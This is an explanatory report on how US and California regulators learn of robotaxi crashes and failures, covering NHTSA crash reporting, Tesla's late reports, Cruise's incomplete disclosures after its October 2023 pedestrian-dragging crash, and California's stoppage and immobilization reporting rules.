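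The CPUC has another way to check for missing reports. Each quarter, companies give it a list of individual collisions that includes the identification number of any related federal report. Staff can pick out the collisions without a number and ask whether each one fell below the federal threshold.

Officials in Arizona and Texas can download the public version of the federal data. NHTSA may not give them anything it has to keep confidential, so they might lack the narrative of a crash in their own state unless the company provides it.

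### Tesla's late reports

The deadlines depend on when a company learns of a crash. NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla on August 19, 2025, after noticing that many of the company's reports described crashes from several months earlier or more (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla was required to report most of those crashes within one or five days of learning about them.

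Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. According to NHTSA (2025), the company attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

On September 25, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), that listed about 120 crash reports. For each one, the agency asked when Tesla first received notice of the crash and why the report took so long. Some reports listed an "Internal Data Process Review" as the source of Tesla's information, so NHTSA asked how employees had discovered those crashes. It also requested a history of outages in Tesla's databases and in the flow of data from its cars, because early information suggested that faulty communication modules might have contributed to the delays.

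These questions matter because the order's reporting deadline starts when a company has notice of a crash. If a car never transmitted its crash data, Tesla may not have known about the crash, and the deadline may not have started. If the data reached Tesla's servers and nobody looked at it, NHTSA has a good argument that Tesla had notice, since the order's definition of notice includes vehicle reports and information from internal sources. If unread data didn't count, a company could postpone its reports by neglecting its own monitoring.

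NHTSA also had information about customer claims involving Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving systems that the company might never have reported. It asked for a list of every such crash since August 2021. Late reports are fairly easy to detect because the form gives the month of the crash. The agency can find a missing report only if someone else tells it about the crash.

Tesla had until November 6 to answer. NHTSA was still gathering information for the inquiry on October 10, when it sent the company another letter. The inquiry mainly concerns partially automated cars. Most of these belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may have to rely on the owners to learn of a crash. A robotaxi company owns or closely monitors its fleet and usually has much better data, so it has less excuse for reporting crashes late.

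### Why crash counts mislead

The order produces a public list of crashes, but ranking companies by their number of entries shows very little about how likely each car was to crash, because the count also depends on fleet size. As of August 2025, Tesla had 2,308 of just over 2,600 reported Level 2 crashes, or nearly 90%, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. Tesla also had the largest fleet of such cars in the country.

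Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. Suppose one company reports 200 crashes in 40 million miles and another reports 10 in 500,000 miles. The first has 20 times as many crashes, but it has only 5 per million miles, while the second has 20. Even the rates may not be comparable if one fleet drives mostly on freeways and the other in crowded city centers.

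A company's ability to detect crashes also affects how many it reports. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. The better-informed company then looks more dangerous. Changes to the order also alter the totals. If reports of minor robotaxi crashes fell after June 2025, the new damage threshold could explain the drop even if driving had not improved.

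The list doesn't show who was at fault either. In the July 2026 crash in Los Angeles, a human driver hit a pedestrian, crossed the center line and then struck a Waymo. Waymo had to report the crash, and its report records a serious injury to the pedestrian. A count of Waymo's reports of serious pedestrian injuries would include this crash, although, according to The Machine Record, the Waymo never touched the pedestrian.

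NHTSA refused commenters' requests to collect mileage. In its May 2026 response, it called the order an early-warning mechanism and said it could ask for mileage in a follow-up investigation. That is partly right for finding defects, because one crash can reveal a dangerous flaw whatever the crash rate. But if a company reports ten similar crashes, staff need to know how far its cars have driven to judge whether the problem is getting worse. Honigman quotes an earlier NHTSA plan to consider fleet size and mileage in the permanent rule, so the agency has seen some value in these figures.

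California has partly filled this gap with the DMV's 2026 rules, which require robotaxi companies to report each vehicle's autonomous miles every quarter. Analysts can combine those figures with the crash reports to calculate crash rates for California, and could do so for each vehicle if the department releases enough detail.

The entries contain errors. In its guide to the data, NHTSA acknowledges that companies have classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, so some crashes are in the wrong category. Some reports omit the type of system. If a vehicle identification number is missing or wrong, NHTSA may fail to link reports of the same crash, and an analyst may count that crash more than once. The agency was working with companies to correct the classifications, but it publishes what they submit, apart from redactions and a few fields it generates itself.

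Several organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, raised concerns about public access to the data or about its accuracy and completeness. Others proposed independent verification of the reports. NHTSA declined, arguing that verification would delay the first report, when the evidence is still fresh. That is a good reason to accept the first report unverified, but it doesn't rule out checking a sample later.

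The agency compares the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints to see whether companies have left anything out. This works best for crashes that other people saw, and least well for those nobody saw, such as when an empty robotaxi hits a bollard at night and drives away.

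## What Cruise told officials after the October 2023 crash

Many people saw the aftermath of the crash that led to Cruise losing its driverless permits in California. It happened at a downtown San Francisco intersection, firefighters had to lift the robotaxi off the victim, and bystanders posted videos. Yet all three agencies that regulated the company still did not know after their first briefings that the car had dragged her.

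The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to examine Cruise's dealings with officials. Cruise filed the report with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but they did not interview the regulators. A technical appendix by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructs the crash.

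### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi carrying no passengers drove across Market Street alongside a human-driven Nissan. A woman had entered the far crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, threw her into the robotaxi's path, and drove away.

The robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. It had started to brake a quarter of a second before the impact, which slowed it only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her.

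The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Its software's response to a collision depended partly on where the impact was, and a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. But just before this impact, the lidar sensors that helped locate collisions detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which triggered a pullover in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from recognizing this.

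The car therefore set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped when the software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others. Quinn Emanuel reports that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over.

Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realized that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. It also said the impact itself may have been unavoidable. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) points to a calculation in the body of Exponent's report that suggests the car could have avoided it. According to that calculation, the woman entered the robotaxi's lane 21.5 feet ahead of it, when it was traveling at 18.4 mph, and braking at that moment would have avoided her. The figures are plausible. A car braking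 hard on a dry road, at about 0.8 g, needs some 14 feet to stop from that speed, which leaves about a quarter of a second to react, too little for most people but possibly enough for a computer.

### What the company knew by morning

Remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving. A Cruise employee interviewed some of them on October 10 and 12. According to the interview notes, one contractor had seen the woman on the hood and could "see and hear the bumps", and another had seen the car already pulling over. Koopman infers that they knew of the dragging almost immediately. The notes are good evidence that the contractors knew the car had moved, but it is less clear from the notes whether they understood that the woman was under it. Quinn Emanuel could not ask them because one declined an interview and the other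 did not respond.

Another contractor reached the scene that night and saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. He photographed the trail. Neither his observations nor those of the remote staff seem to have reached the people managing the crisis, who independently worked out what had happened over the next few hours.

| Time on October 3 | Inside Cruise |
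|---|---|
| 2:14 a.m. | The car's full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, becomes available, but nobody receives a notification |
| 2:23 a.m. | The photographs from the scene are in the company's incident database |
| 3:45 a.m. | Matt Wood, director of systems integrity, tells the crisis chat channel that the car moved after the impact; 77 employees are in the channel |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people join a crisis meeting, which discusses the movement |
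| 6:28 a.m. | A link to the full video appears in the channel |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide not to correct the company's press statement |

Wood had worked it out from data the car sent to the remote assistance center. When a colleague asked whether the woman was under the car while it moved, he replied, "I believe so." His reply came a little over six hours after the crash and more than five hours before Cruise first briefed an official.

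Even then, not everyone who would speak to officials knew about the dragging. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, told Quinn Emanuel that he learned of it around noon. The vice president for global government affairs said she first noticed the car's second movement while showing the video to the mayor's transportation adviser, although she is on the attendance list for the 6:00 a.m. meeting.

At midday, engineers gave the senior leaders a detailed analysis, with a chart of the car's movements. They asked whether Cruise should take its fleet off the road until it had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify doing so. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

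### City officials

Cruise briefed five groups of officials on October 3, and reporters had been calling since the night before.

| Audience | First briefing | When it learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | 9:05 or 10:05 a.m. (Quinn Emanuel gives both times) | Unclear |
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m. | From the full video, which Cruise sent that afternoon |
| California DMV and Highway Patrol | 11:30 a.m. | From another agency, probably by October 10 |
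| CPUC | About 12:30 p.m. | October 19 at the latest |
| City transportation, police and fire officials | 3:30 p.m. | During the briefing |
| Reporters | Overnight | By October 6, from a local politician |

In most of the meetings with officials, someone from Cruise gave a short summary, Wood shared his screen to play the full video, and the team waited for questions.

He briefed the mayor's transportation adviser by video conference and played the video twice over an unreliable connection. Neither he nor the Cruise vice president who joined him on the call mentioned the dragging. According to the vice president, the adviser noticed that the car moved again but did not ask about the dragging.

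That afternoon, Cruise showed the full video to the city's transportation agency, police and fire department, and this time it played without interruption. Some at Cruise had worried about showing the transportation agency any video because they expected leaks to the press. David Estrada, who ran government affairs, had complained that the agency's official was "only capable of looking for fault on us".

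A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. Wood replayed the video up to half a dozen times, and someone asked directly whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Cruise said yes, and Wood explained that the car had been trying to pull over.

Two of the four Cruise employees in that meeting were watching the full video for the first time. One told Quinn Emanuel that seeing the car start again was like a "jolt of lightning". So the second movement was easy enough to spot for people who could see the whole recording, but none of the officials who spotted it had the power to suspend a permit.

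### NHTSA

Cruise offered NHTSA a briefing at 7:25 a.m. The agency replied with a list of topics it wanted covered, including how the car had moved before and after the impact, and whether the driving system or remote staff could tell that someone was trapped underneath. A full answer about the car's movement would have had to include the dragging.

In a preparatory meeting, Alicia Fenrick, a deputy general counsel at Cruise, called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to an employee's notes. The team's talking points included an answer in case NHTSA raised the movement, and a statement for Fenrick to make that Cruise had not identified a fault in the car's response. The team also chose to play the full video so that nobody could accuse Cruise of hiding anything.

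Wood was working from home, and his connection kept failing. He played the video two or three times, but it froze or went blank. At least two participants recalled that he once paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. An official asked whether remote staff could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and then whether the sensors could. He said yes to both questions. The second answer is hard to reconcile with Exponent's findings that the car's cameras captured the woman's legs but the driving system never recognized that a person was under the car.

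Someone also remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath, though witnesses disagree about whether Wood or a NHTSA official said it first. The remark was probably about the rescue, since first responders had told the remote staff to keep the car still. But a listener could easily have concluded that the car had stayed still throughout, and nobody from Cruise corrected that impression.

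Andrew Rubenstein, a Cruise lawyer who was on the call, told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. He expected NHTSA to have questions once it saw a complete copy. Cruise sent one at 1:40 p.m. Ten days later a NHTSA official told the company that the agency had learned of the dragging from this copy.

Cruise's written reports were worse. At 2:37 p.m., less than an hour after sending the video, Cruise filed its one-day report under the Standing General Order. The form requires a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's narrative ended before the robotaxi moved again and dragged the woman. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging had written the draft and sent it for approval to a group that included Fenrick and Rubenstein, who had both just been in the NHTSA meeting. The reviewers changed the description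 of the Nissan from "launching" the woman to "deflecting" her. According to Quinn Emanuel, nobody discussed adding the dragging.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its ten-day report. The paralegal had asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", referring to her condition, but the paralegal thought the reply covered both questions. He filed a report saying there were no updates, and no lawyer reviewed it first. Cruise added the dragging on November 3, after General Motors pressed for it.

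In its September 2024 *Consent Order*, NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both incomplete reports. According to the order, Cruise also reviewed its older crash reports and found four more that needed extra detail about the driving system's part in the crash. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries. They suggest that Cruise habitually filed incomplete narratives before October 2023, so the confusion on the day of the crash only partly explains the omission.

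### The California DMV and the CPUC

At 8:28 a.m. Estrada emailed the DMV's director a summary of the crash that did not mention the second movement. He had missed both early-morning meetings, but he was in the chat channel where Wood had posted the news nearly five hours earlier.

He and Bleich then met the director at Cruise's offices at 11:30 a.m., when they already had an appointment to discuss expanding the fleet. Other Cruise employees and eight DMV and Highway Patrol officials joined online. Wood shared his screen again, and what the officials saw on it became the central dispute in the case.

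According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage Cruise showed the department ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The department says it learned of the second movement from another government agency, which the order does not name. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. Most of Cruise's participants in the meeting supported that account, but one shared the DMV's recollection. Wood, who played the video, had apologized to a colleague for "bandwidth issues" when the meeting ended. A forensic check confirmed that he had the full video on his computer, but could not establish what he had played.

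Quinn Emanuel concluded that Wood probably played the full video and that the officials quite possibly could not see the end of it. Before the meeting, Cruise had cut clips of 4 and 12 seconds that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman. Neither clip matches the DMV's description of footage that continued until the car stopped. The DMV also later asked for the nine camera views, which is the format of the full video. If the full video froze after the car first stopped, both Cruise's account of what it played and the DMV's account of what it saw could be accurate. Cruise may instead have played a 14-second version that included the impact.

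Both sides agree that nobody told the DMV about the dragging. Some Cruise employees recalled Wood saying that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition", a technical term for a safe, controlled stop. A DMV engineer might have understood from this that the car tried to pull over, but nobody could have learned from it that a woman was underneath. The term does not appear in the notes from the meeting.

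On October 10, the DMV asked for the full video by midnight, but Cruise did not send it. On October 13 it presented a nine-minute compilation from six cameras, which left out the low front cameras that most clearly showed the impact and the second movement. An official asked where the nine-camera view was, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day. At a meeting on October 16, a DMV official said Cruise had misled the department. A Highway Patrol official said the company had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer important facts. The suspension followed eight days later.

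A Cruise government affairs manager phoned the CPUC and worked from approved talking points that left out the dragging. The CPUC's analyst mainly asked about passenger safety. The manager says he offered to show her the video and she declined, but she says in a sworn declaration that he made no offer. Two internal exchanges from October, before the CPUC accused Cruise of withholding information, support his account. Even if he did offer, she had no way of knowing that the video showed something he had not told her.

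On October 5, the commission's enforcement staff asked Cruise for details and footage within 14 days. Cruise replied on the last day. It wrote that the car had tried to reach a minimal risk condition "by pulling out of the lane", but again did not say that the woman was underneath. The accompanying video did show the dragging.

### Reporters

Cruise gave reporters a false account of the crash. Shortly after midnight, its communications staff drafted a background statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact. They did not yet know this was wrong. They knew by the end of the 6:45 a.m. leadership meeting, but they kept giving the statement to reporters into the afternoon. CNBC and ABC News were among the outlets that published versions of it.

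Cruise also kept showing reporters a 21-second video that ended around the moment of impact. One employee said the leaders' position was to share nothing more "unless we're backed into a corner". The head of communications reasoned that regulators had received all the information and that Cruise owed the press nothing. Quinn Emanuel called the practice "untrue and inappropriate".

On October 5 a Forbes reporter asked Cruise about an allegation he had heard from Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, that the car had dragged the woman at least 20 feet. Cruise did not answer. Forbes published the allegation the next day, apparently the first public report of the dragging. The false sentence stayed in Cruise's prepared material until October 13, when a company lawyer objected to it.

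On the morning of October 3, a Cruise engineer had pointed out in the crisis channel that anyone could deduce the dragging by comparing footage from before the impact with social media videos showing where the car ended up.

### Could the video speak for itself?

Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that they had expected the video to "speak for itself" and believed that officials would see the dragging, ask about it, and get an answer. The afternoon meeting with the city supports their account, because that is roughly what happened there. Cruise also sent NHTSA a copy of the video within hours, which a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to do.

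But the video was a poor way to convey the most important fact about the crash, which was that the car had dragged the woman. This second movement lasted about seven seconds and was visible in one of nine small pictures. By then, some of the DMV officials reportedly had their heads in their hands because they had just watched the car hit her. Bleich, who was in the same meeting, says he was watching the officials' reactions instead of the screen and left still unaware of the dragging.

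It was also hard for Cruise to rely on the video once its staff had seen it fail. Rubenstein knew within minutes that NHTSA had missed the ending. One interviewee said a colleague left the DMV meeting relieved that nobody had asked about the movement, and another had heard that the colleague said something like "we dodged a bullet". A short phone call to either agency would have fixed the problem, but nobody made one, and senior leaders disbanded the crisis team that evening.

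NHTSA had the recording the same day, but the DMV waited ten days for it. During that time, Cruise had a written request for the video and could tell from a national news story what officials would be looking for.

The defense doesn't work at all for the one-day report. A company cannot leave a required description out of a form just because it sent the agency a video separately. Analysts who screen thousands of these reports would have had no reason to look for a video.

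### The dispute over intent

Quinn Emanuel found "poor leadership" and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but not enough evidence that anyone had set out to mislead them. The firm thought it implausible that Cruise would hide the dragging from the DMV while giving the full video to NHTSA and discussing it with the city, since the agencies were likely to talk to one another. It accepted that two senior employees may have been relieved when the DMV did not notice, but did not think that proved a plan to deceive.

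That reasoning is fairly persuasive about the morning briefings, but less so about the hours and days afterwards. An employee can walk into a meeting intending to show everything, see that the audience has missed the worst part, and decide not to point it out. The firm also relied mainly on the recollections of Cruise's own people, and Cruise was a client with permits at stake. To the firm's credit, its report includes a good deal of evidence that embarrassed Cruise.

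Ten months later, Cruise went further and admitted a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the crash investigation. The company accepted responsibility in a deferred prosecution agreement, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a November 2024 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office. The government can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement's terms within three years.

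The false record was the one-day report, which did not describe the dragging. According to the agreement, this omission made the report inaccurate and incomplete, and Cruise did not correct it in the ten-day update. The agreement's account of the video call matches Quinn Emanuel's. Cruise employees gave a spoken summary that left out the dragging and tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems interfered.

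Because intent was part of the charge that Cruise admitted in the settlement, nobody can cite the law firm's finding on intent as conclusive. But companies sometimes accept such agreements to avoid a trial, and no court tested the evidence. The settlement also does not show that Cruise planned to deceive NHTSA on the call, or resolve the argument with the DMV. The law firm's finding and Cruise's admission may be easier to reconcile than they look, because an intent to "influence" an investigation is broader than an intent to conceal a fact, and Cruise plainly wanted officials to concentrate on the Nissan.

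Koopman, who is less interested in intent, agrees that Cruise's culture contributed to its trouble with regulators, but objects to how much weight the law firm gave to the human driver's part in the crash. A robotaxi will regularly encounter other people's bad driving and has to respond sensibly to it. He points out that this one gained 8 mph in the 2.6 seconds that the woman spent crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. It then lost track of her just after the Nissan hit her a few feet away. Regulators would have wanted to discuss those failures too, but a briefing about the Nissan driver's fault gave them little chance to do so.

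### Why nobody mentioned the dragging

The press coverage explains much of the tone of the briefings. Early stories blamed the robotaxi alone, partly because the fire department's statement left out the Nissan. Cruise counted 165 pieces of coverage, more than for any earlier incident, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Cruise had every right to correct the record, but its lawyers had identified the dragging as the biggest issue by the time it briefed NHTSA, so they had not simply overlooked it.

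If the connection had worked and the video had played properly, NHTSA and the DMV would probably have asked the same questions as the fire department. The one-day report would still have been incomplete, because Cruise prepared it separately.

Some officials' failure to ask questions is a weak excuse for Cruise. NHTSA had asked in writing how the car moved after the impact, and the DMV could not ask about something that, by its account, it had never seen. Some of the blame could still go to officials who did not ask. The mayor's adviser had a chance to, and the CPUC could have demanded an answer in less than 14 days.

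The most important cause was probably Cruise's narrow view of what it had to tell regulators. Rubenstein later drafted an explanation for employees saying that the NHTSA report was meant to notify the agency that a crash had occurred, and Fenrick approved the draft. The senior director of federal affairs maintained that Cruise had gone beyond its obligations. As late as November 1, Rubenstein thought the next update could leave out the dragging because an upcoming recall notice would cover it. If Cruise had taken a broader view of its duty, it would have put one sentence about the dragging in everyone's talking points, and the bad connection and lack of questions would not have mattered much.

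Poor organization made this worse. More than 200 people joined the crisis channel, but nobody was responsible for making sure each agency heard the same facts. The teams prepared separately, and only Wood took part in all four video briefings.

Of the five steps between a failure and official action, only the fourth, reporting the facts that mattered, clearly failed. Cruise noticed the dragging, though more slowly than it could have, and filed its federal report about 17 hours after the crash, within the deadline. The rules did leave one gap. Cruise read them as requiring the DMV's crash form, which includes a written narrative, only for cars on a testing permit, and this car was operating under a deployment permit. The DMV now receives copies of the federal reports, which closes the gap, but in this case the copy would have contained the same incomplete narrative.

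The regulators acted once they had the facts. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 16, and the DMV suspended Cruise's permits 11 days after it received the full video. Cruise kept its driverless cars on San Francisco's streets for three weeks after the crash, apparently without the new software that came with its November recall of 950 driving systems. Cruise said this software would have kept the car stationary after it hit the woman.

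## Failures without a crash, and who reports them

Unlike the Cruise crash, many robotaxi failures leave no victim, no witnesses and no federal form to fill in. A car can block a fire station's driveway, hold up an ambulance or drive past a school bus that is letting children off, without touching anything. NHTSA's Standing General Order covers only physical impacts, so the company does not have to report these failures to the agency, even if the ambulance reaches its patient 40 minutes late.

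Failures like these can be serious enough for a recall. In November 2026, Waymo issued two recalls on the same day for its fleet of 4,488 cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand.

California now requires companies to report some failures that don't involve a crash. For the rest, regulators depend on firefighters, bus drivers, police officers and residents who see something go wrong and record it.

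### Stoppage events

Until 2025, companies' quarterly reports to the CPUC gave only totals for collisions, citations, complaints and a few other categories. The commission could not tell, for example, whether half of a company's complaints came from the same time of day. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma proposed more detailed reports in May 2023, after robotaxis had blocked traffic, interfered with light rail and impeded first responders.

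In its November 2024 decision, the California Public Utilities Commission created a reporting category called the stoppage event. It has three conditions:

- "an AV operating under a CPUC permit has stopped"
- "it cannot proceed without outside assistance"
- the stop lasts at least a specified time

The help can come from remote staff, a field crew, a firefighter or anyone else. Waiting at a red light does not count, but if the car then needs help to move off, the event starts from when it first stopped.

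A company must file an individual report on every stoppage event of two minutes or more. The report gives the vehicle, the coordinates, the start and end times, whether a passenger was aboard and how the car got moving again. If staff had to go to the car, it also gives the times they set out and arrived. The company must state whether the car blocked a travel lane, a bike lane, a crosswalk, an intersection, a transit vehicle, a fire station or responders driving with lights and sirens. Stops of 30 seconds or more go into monthly fleet statistics, such as the median time to resolve a stop and the share of stops that required manual removal.

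Commission staff proposed requiring companies to report every time a car entered a minimal risk condition. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox argued that state rules require cars to be able to make such stops and that many are harmless, so companies should report only those in which someone had to retrieve the car. San Francisco thought that reports on every call for remote assistance could be useful. The commission settled on a requirement between these positions.

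That choice made a large difference on December 20, 2025, when a power outage put out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times that day, and field staff or first responders had to move the car in fewer than 4% of those cases. Under the companies' proposal, the commission would have received details of only about 60 of these stops.

Some troublesome stops still fall outside the definition of a stoppage event. If a car stops in front of an ambulance for three minutes and then drives off by itself, the stop doesn't count because the car needed no assistance. If a car blocks a fire engine for 90 seconds until remote staff help it, the stop affects the fleet statistics, but the commission does not learn where it happened.

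The company also decides whether to report that its car was blocking emergency responders, and it may not know that this happened. The car's cameras might show a line of traffic behind the car but not the ambulance six vehicles back.

The commission learns of illegal maneuvers another way. Since 2025, companies have had to list each citation and complaint separately, with its time and location. The commission hopes to use these to find problems before someone gets hurt. But when a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus, the incident is listed only if an officer cites the company or somebody complains.

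Companies had to apply the full definition from April 2025, and the first reports using it were due on August 1, more than two years after Shiroma's proposal. In the meantime, driverless passenger service had grown from about 672,000 miles in the summer of 2023 to more than two million in the spring of 2024.

San Francisco had asked the commission to make companies report all their earlier unplanned stops in driverless service. The commission instead started the requirement in January 2025, so its quarterly reports contain no detailed record of the stalls that city officials complained about before the August 2023 vote. For that period, outsiders have to rely on what city workers and residents happened to write down.

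### The DMV's narrower category

The California DMV has its own category, vehicle immobilization. Its 2026 rules define this as "a stop on a public road in an active travel lane" by a driverless car that can't continue driving and that someone must retrieve or drive, at the scene or remotely.

The last condition excludes most stalls. Remote assistance staff advise the car but do not drive it, so a stop does not count as an immobilization if the car gets moving after their advice. If the rule had applied on the day of the San Francisco outage, it would have covered at most about 64 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops.

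The reporting form is less clear than the definition. One of its options for how a car left the lane is "moved by command issued by the remote assistant". Some companies might therefore report stops that others leave out, which would make their totals hard to compare.

For each immobilization, the company reports the time, place, speed limit and how long the car was stopped, in minutes. It also reports whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of its cars were stuck within 50 meters of one another. The last item is useful because a group of stalled robotaxis can close a street even where a single one would leave room to pass.

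The DMV requires different reports at different stages:

| Report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Paid driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immobilizations | No | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | No | No |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| Miles driven by the system | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

A company reports less information, and less often, once it starts charging for driverless rides. The DMV has a good reason not to ask robotaxi companies to report system failures, since it counts only those in which a human took over. For deployed vehicles, the requirement to report these failures applies to cars that need a person ready to drive.

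The DMV collects no regular braking data from paid service, where companies like Waymo do most of their driving, and the reason is less clear. In testing, a company must report when its system brakes harder than 5 meters per second squared (about 0.5 g) for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph). Sensors can record such braking whether or not anyone is in the driver's seat.

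The braking rule applies only on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, the California DMV argues that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and that a broader rule would produce too many reports of cars braking sensibly. But the rule leaves out 25 mph city streets, where robotaxis spend much of their time.

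Braking data from those streets could partly make up for the reports of minor rear-end collisions that NHTSA no longer receives.

### Why California dropped disengagement reports

For years, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements, meaning every switch out of autonomous mode. A switch counted whether the test driver took over because the software failed, as a precaution, or for some routine purpose.

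That made the numbers a poor guide to safety. Suppose two companies test identical software on the same streets. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 50 times. The second tells its drivers to wait until they are sure the car is making a mistake, and they take over 10 times. The second company's software looks five times better only because the company took more risks.

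The DMV's first draft of the new rules, published in April 2025, kept disengagement reports. Companies objected that drivers often take over for reasons unrelated to any failure, and the department agreed. It now requires companies to report system failures in cars with a safety driver and immobilizations in cars without one.

A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the driving system from reliably doing its share of the driving. If the test driver took over in response, the company must report the failure and describe its cause in plain language, even if a later simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened.

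The new count should contain far fewer irrelevant events, but companies have more discretion over what to report. If the software works as its engineers intended and still misreads a police officer's hand signal, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. The definition includes performance that is "degraded or inhibited", but a mistake the software makes with high confidence may not qualify. The old rule required the company to report the takeover in either case. The DMV could check how companies use this discretion by asking for a sample of the takeovers they decided not to report.

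The end of disengagement reports probably matters less to passengers in San Francisco than the attention the reports used to get would suggest, because they described test cars, and a robotaxi in paid driverless service has no driver to take over.

### What quarterly reports can and cannot do

Quarterly reports are good for finding patterns. If a company's cars keep stalling near the same fire station, staff can see it in the coordinates. They can also check whether stalls got shorter after a software update, or whether field crews now take longer to arrive. As with crashes, they can use the mileage that companies report to the DMV to compare rates as well as totals.

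But a quarterly report comes far too late to stop a fault that is already on the road. The CPUC's reports are due a month after each quarter ends, so a fault that appears on July 1 may not be reported until November 1. At its September 2026 pace, Waymo would provide more than six million driverless rides in California in those four months.

The CPUC's staff had proposed monthly reports on trips and unplanned stops, due on the 10th of the following month, and San Francisco supported the proposal. The companies called monthly reports too burdensome and questioned whether the CPUC's staff could keep up with them. Cruise said it would have to hire more people.

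The commission chose quarterly reports but noted that its staff could ask for urgent information at any time. Some fleets can evidently report monthly, since the DMV now requires it for driverless test cars.

Even a monthly report would have revealed the July fault only on August 10. The quickest improvement would be to require faster reports of the worst events. Companies already have to identify the stops that blocked emergency responders, so the CPUC could require reports of those few stops within a day or two and leave the rest for the quarterly report.

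### The December 2025 power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation caused a power outage in San Francisco. The city's most detailed account of the robotaxi problems that followed is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the CPUC for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency management departments.

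| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to spend time moving it |
| About 3:00 p.m. | City dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for first responders |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th Streets, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first ask Waymo to move that car |
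| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that is completely blocking Grant Avenue and holding up another fire unit |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about the Grant Avenue car |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends service, and the city calls again about the car blocking the ambulance |
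| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One employee stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

The hotline had also failed during an earlier emergency, on June 8, 2025. Dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. Neither episode required a crash report, so the federal rules would not have alerted regulators to the June failure before the later one.

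Waymo later told the CPUC that from about 5 p.m. its cars had sent remote assistance staff an unusual number of requests for confirmation. The staff took longer than normal to answer, and some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) quotes this explanation in its own filing.

Hundreds of cars depended on the same group of remote staff, and the outage made many of them ask for help at once. Each request may have been reasonable, so reports on individual cars can easily miss this weakness. The city's dispatchers then ran into a similar bottleneck on the hotline.

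### What officials had to ask for later

That night, city officials knew about some blocked streets, mainly because residents called or emergency crews came across the cars, but they did not know how many Waymos had stalled across the city. On January 6, 2026, a CPUC judge asked the companies and other parties how the stalls had affected first responders. At a conference three days later, Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars, claiming it was confidential.

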